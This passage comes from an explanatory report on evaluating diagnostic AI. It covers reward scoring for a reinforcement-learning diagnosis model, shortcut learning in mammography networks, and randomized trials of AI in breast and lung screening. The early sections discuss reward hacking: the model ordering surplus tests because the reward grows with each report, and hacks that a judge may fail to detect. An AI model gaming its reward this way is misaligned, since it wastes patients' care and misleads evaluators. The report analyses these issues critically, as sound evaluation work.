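A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them, and 1 with all of them. Reports earn nothing if the diagnosis is wrong.

The credit d also discourages padding an answer with extra diagnoses. When a patient has one recorded disease and the model names two, even a perfect match scores only 1 ÷ (0.3 × 2 + 0.7) = 0.77, which is below the threshold of 0.85, so the model gets no credit. A partial match, such as an overly broad diagnosis, also falls below the threshold. This scoring is much stricter than the formula Hua and colleagues used, but it suits a final diagnosis better than an early list of possibilities.

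The simulated hospital releases findings from the published case and reports when a test is unavailable. Reporting a test as unavailable avoids inventing a result that reveals the diagnosis, although it can show which tests the original doctors did not order. The researchers also had a language model prepare the case records without naming the diagnosis, and they blocked the search tool from finding the original article.

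They then tested the models on 2,500 cases:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Correct, with at least half of the test findings | Average share of findings obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example consultations | 24.7% | 18.8% | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 32.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning made the model more accurate and more thorough. But the reward increases with every additional image report, whether or not a doctor would need it, and includes no penalty for tests, so the model could learn to order too much. After reinforcement learning, it took 17.8 work-up steps per case instead of 10.2, while the number of actions that revealed something new rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. Some of the extra steps were literature searches, which do not count as revealing something new, so not all of the increase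 was waste.

Two physicians reviewed 200 cases in which the automatic scoring had accepted the model's diagnosis as correct. In 83% of these cases, they rated the model at least 4 out of 5 for basing its diagnosis on the evidence. This suggests that the model often used the evidence it found, but the review did not cover the reasoning behind diagnoses scored as wrong.

### What a lower hacking rate leaves unproved

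If the judge detects little hacking, the model may have stopped hacking or found a method the judge does not recognize. To tell these apart, people would need to read a random sample of answers from before and after the penalties, without knowing which were which. Lai and colleagues read high-scoring conversations daily, which was a good way to find new hacks but could not show how common they were, because those conversations were not a random sample.

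Training can also weaken abilities that the main score does not measure. Zhan and colleagues sometimes replaced a requested image with one of the wrong body part. Their model caught 73.3% of these errors before reinforcement learning and 52.6% afterwards, even though training included a reward for noticing faulty images. They suspect this part of the training was too imprecise, and they caution that the two versions of the model did not encounter exactly the same errors.

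A model learns how common each disease is in its training cases, even if it never exploits the judge. Journals and teaching websites favor unusual cases, so a ranking of diagnoses that correctly receives the most reward in training can be wrong for most hospital patients. Penalizing vague or impossible answers would not correct this.

A model can also lose reward for finding a disease that the original doctors missed. Under the scoring used by Zhan and colleagues, a model that named the missed disease alongside the recorded diagnosis would get no credit for either. All four projects tested their models on cases or questions with known answers, so none of them shows how the models would do on active cases.

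## Breast screening, from shortcuts in old mammograms to a randomized trial

Breast screening is one of the few fields in which researchers have both documented shortcuts in stored images and tested a diagnostic program on tens of thousands of new patients. These shortcuts can let a model score well on old images without detecting cancer. The randomized trial shows what happened when radiologists used a diagnostic program before anyone knew which women had cancer.

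### A model that saw no breast tissue

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. It often has a small label near the edge, called a view marker, that shows which breast was imaged and from what angle. Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, erased everything except these markers and trained a network to predict cancer from them. Its AUROC was 0.691 on exams from Washington University in St. Louis and 0.542 on exams from a British collection.

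In the American training data, 2.6% of images without a marker showed cancer, compared with 1.2% of images with one. The network could therefore do better than guessing by giving higher scores to images without a marker. Tsue and colleagues don't explain the difference in cancer rates.

The missing markers may not account for the whole result. In the American test data, 43% of the images with cancer had no marker, compared with 24% of the others. A rule based only on whether the marker was missing would have an AUROC of about 0.59. The network may also have used differences between the markers. The comparison with the network's result is rough, because these counts cover single images and include women who already had a suspected cancer.

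The experiment shows that the markers contained information about the diagnosis. The researchers erased the markers before training any of their full models, so the results don't show how much an ordinary network would have relied on them.

### Inflated scores and three repairs

The first full model had an AUROC of 0.945 on the combined American and British test exams, but only 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones. Like the pneumonia network trained at two hospitals, the model could raise its combined score by recognizing which country an exam came from. Cancer was present in 31.4% of the British exams, because that collection deliberately included many cancers, and in 0.9% of the American ones. AUROC compares exams with cancer to exams without it, and based on the published counts, 77% of the pairs in the combined test consisted of a British exam with cancer and an American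 exam without. The model's AUROC was 0.367 higher on these pairs than on pairs of an American exam with cancer and a British exam without.

The data also mixed screening exams with diagnostic exams, which doctors order when they have a reason to suspect cancer. At the American site, 10.2% of the diagnostic exams showed cancer. A model that recognizes diagnostic exams is relying on the doctor's suspicion, which doesn't help in screening. After the researchers addressed the difference between countries, the AUROC at the American site was still 0.903 for both kinds of exam together, but about 0.86 for either kind alone.

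They made three changes in turn, with these results on screening exams:

| Training data | AUROC, both countries | AUROC, American | AUROC, British |
|---|---|---|---|
| View markers erased | 0.945 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Also equal numbers from each country | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.918 |
| Also no diagnostic exams | 0.905 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

The pooled score fell with each change while the scores within each country rose. A developer who looked only at the pooled score would have chosen the worst of the three models. The improvement in the American score is uncertain because that test set contained only 102 cancers.

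One shortcut remained in the final network, which still tended to give higher scores to exams from a newer scanner model, where cancer was more common. There were too few American cancers from the older scanner to balance the data. All the test exams also came from the two sources used in training, so the study does not show how well the repaired network would work elsewhere. The company Whiterabbit AI funded the work.

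### How the Swedish trial changed screening

In many European programs, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this routine with one in which a commercial program, Transpara, decided how many radiologists would read each exam. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure. A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of the two routines after their mammograms had been taken. In the AI group, the program gave each exam a score from 1 to 10:

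| AI score | Radiologists | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% or so | Two | The same, with instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

The radiologists first read the images without the marks, then turned the marks on. They made the final decision in every case and recalled only 38.9% of the women in the bottom row.

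Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report the final results, which include two years of follow-up. Together, the two papers and the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) give this picture:

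| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The increases in cancers found and in sensitivity were statistically significant.

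### Cancers found between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some grow quickly and were not visible at the last screening, while others were visible but radiologists missed them. According to ecancer, an estimated 20% to 30% of interval cancers could have been spotted on the earlier mammogram.

A dataset labeled only from the screening visit would count women with these cancers as healthy, which can distort a model's test results. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI program on stored mammograms from 1,254 women with breast cancer. The program gave its highest score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers. With labels from the screening visit alone, the program would appear to catch 93% of cancers instead of 80%. The 122 interval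 cancers to which it gave the highest score would count as false alarms, although the women had cancer or soon developed it.

Follow-up partly solves the selective labeling problem, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms. Tsue and colleagues also used follow-up, labeling an exam as cancer if a biopsy found a tumor within 12 months, and as healthy only after two years without one. Follow-up still misses slow-growing tumors that cause no symptoms in that time.

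In MASAI, the rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a reduction of 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. The ecancer report states that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but these numbers are small.

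### More cancers found, or more overdiagnosis?

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless chance made the reduction in interval cancers look smaller than it was, most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have appeared within two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening or later. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and the women went through unnecessary treatment.

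The higher sensitivity does not settle this, because only interval cancers count as missed. If all 76 extra cancers were harmless and AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338 of 431).

The types of cancer give some indication of whether the 76 extra cases were likely to be harmful. Of these, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into the surrounding tissue, and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cases of the main in situ type, which are the most likely to be harmless, and about half of the extra cases of that type were high-grade. However, 33 of the extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

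Experts interpret the extra cancers differently. Springer Medicine reports that Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti, commenting on the trial's interim results, asked whether the additional in situ cancers reflected overdiagnosis. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says a real benefit is more likely, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a dangerous cancer caught early and one that would never have grown would both be expected to be small. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so the effect on both is unknown. Later screening rounds could help, because if the extra cancers were simply found early, the group without AI should gradually catch up in the number found.

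### What randomization settles

Because a computer assigned the women at random, the two groups should differ only by chance in age, family history and every other factor that affects cancer, including unrecorded ones. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the new procedure caused the increase in cancers found among these women. The diagnoses came from biopsies and surgery, and this conclusion doesn't depend on knowing how the program worked.

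For the same reason, the trial does not show which features of a mammogram the program uses. The program could still depend on a shortcut that did no damage at these four sites. Every image came from one manufacturer's machines, so a cue that differs between manufacturers could not have affected the ranking of the women, though it could in a clinic with several kinds of machine. The researchers also had no data on race or ethnicity, and most of the radiologists were experienced, so the results may not hold for other populations or for beginners.

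MASAI also tested radiologists and a program working together, so its results don't measure the program's diagnostic skill alone. The benefit could have come from the scores, the marks, the second reading of high-risk exams or some combination. The radiologists knew which exams belonged to the AI group, which may have changed how carefully they read them. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, that added AI to screening in other ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. They suggest that the difference may come from the software or from how the radiologists used it.

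### A lung cancer trial that found no benefit

A program can work as intended and still not help patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by British family doctors. On randomly chosen days, an AI program moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue.

| Median time from X-ray | With AI prioritization | Without it |
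|---|---|---|
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* explains that the hospitals had not changed any step after the X-ray report. Radiologists reported X-rays after 34 hours instead of 47, but saving 13 hours makes little difference if a diagnosis takes six weeks.

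Radiologists could see the program's findings on all days, so the trial tested only the effect of the queue's order, not how well the program detected cancer. The trial also gives a reason to be cautious about early results. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* had reported interim figures of 27 days to a CT scan with prioritization and 32 without, but the difference disappeared in the full analysis.

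Sánchez describes a similar gap between a model's skill and its usefulness in a randomized trial with written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A model's high score on its own therefore does not show that doctors will diagnose better with it.

### The time and cost of a trial

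MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026. Because interval cancers are rare, it needed about 100,000 women just to rule out a substantial increase in them. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

An even larger trial has begun recruiting in England, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million.

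Software can change before such a trial ends. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* used stored mammograms to compare version 1.7 of what appears to be the same program with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5% compared with 45.0%). A hospital that buys the newer version can't assume it will reproduce the trial's results, but repeating a five-year trial for every update would be impractical.
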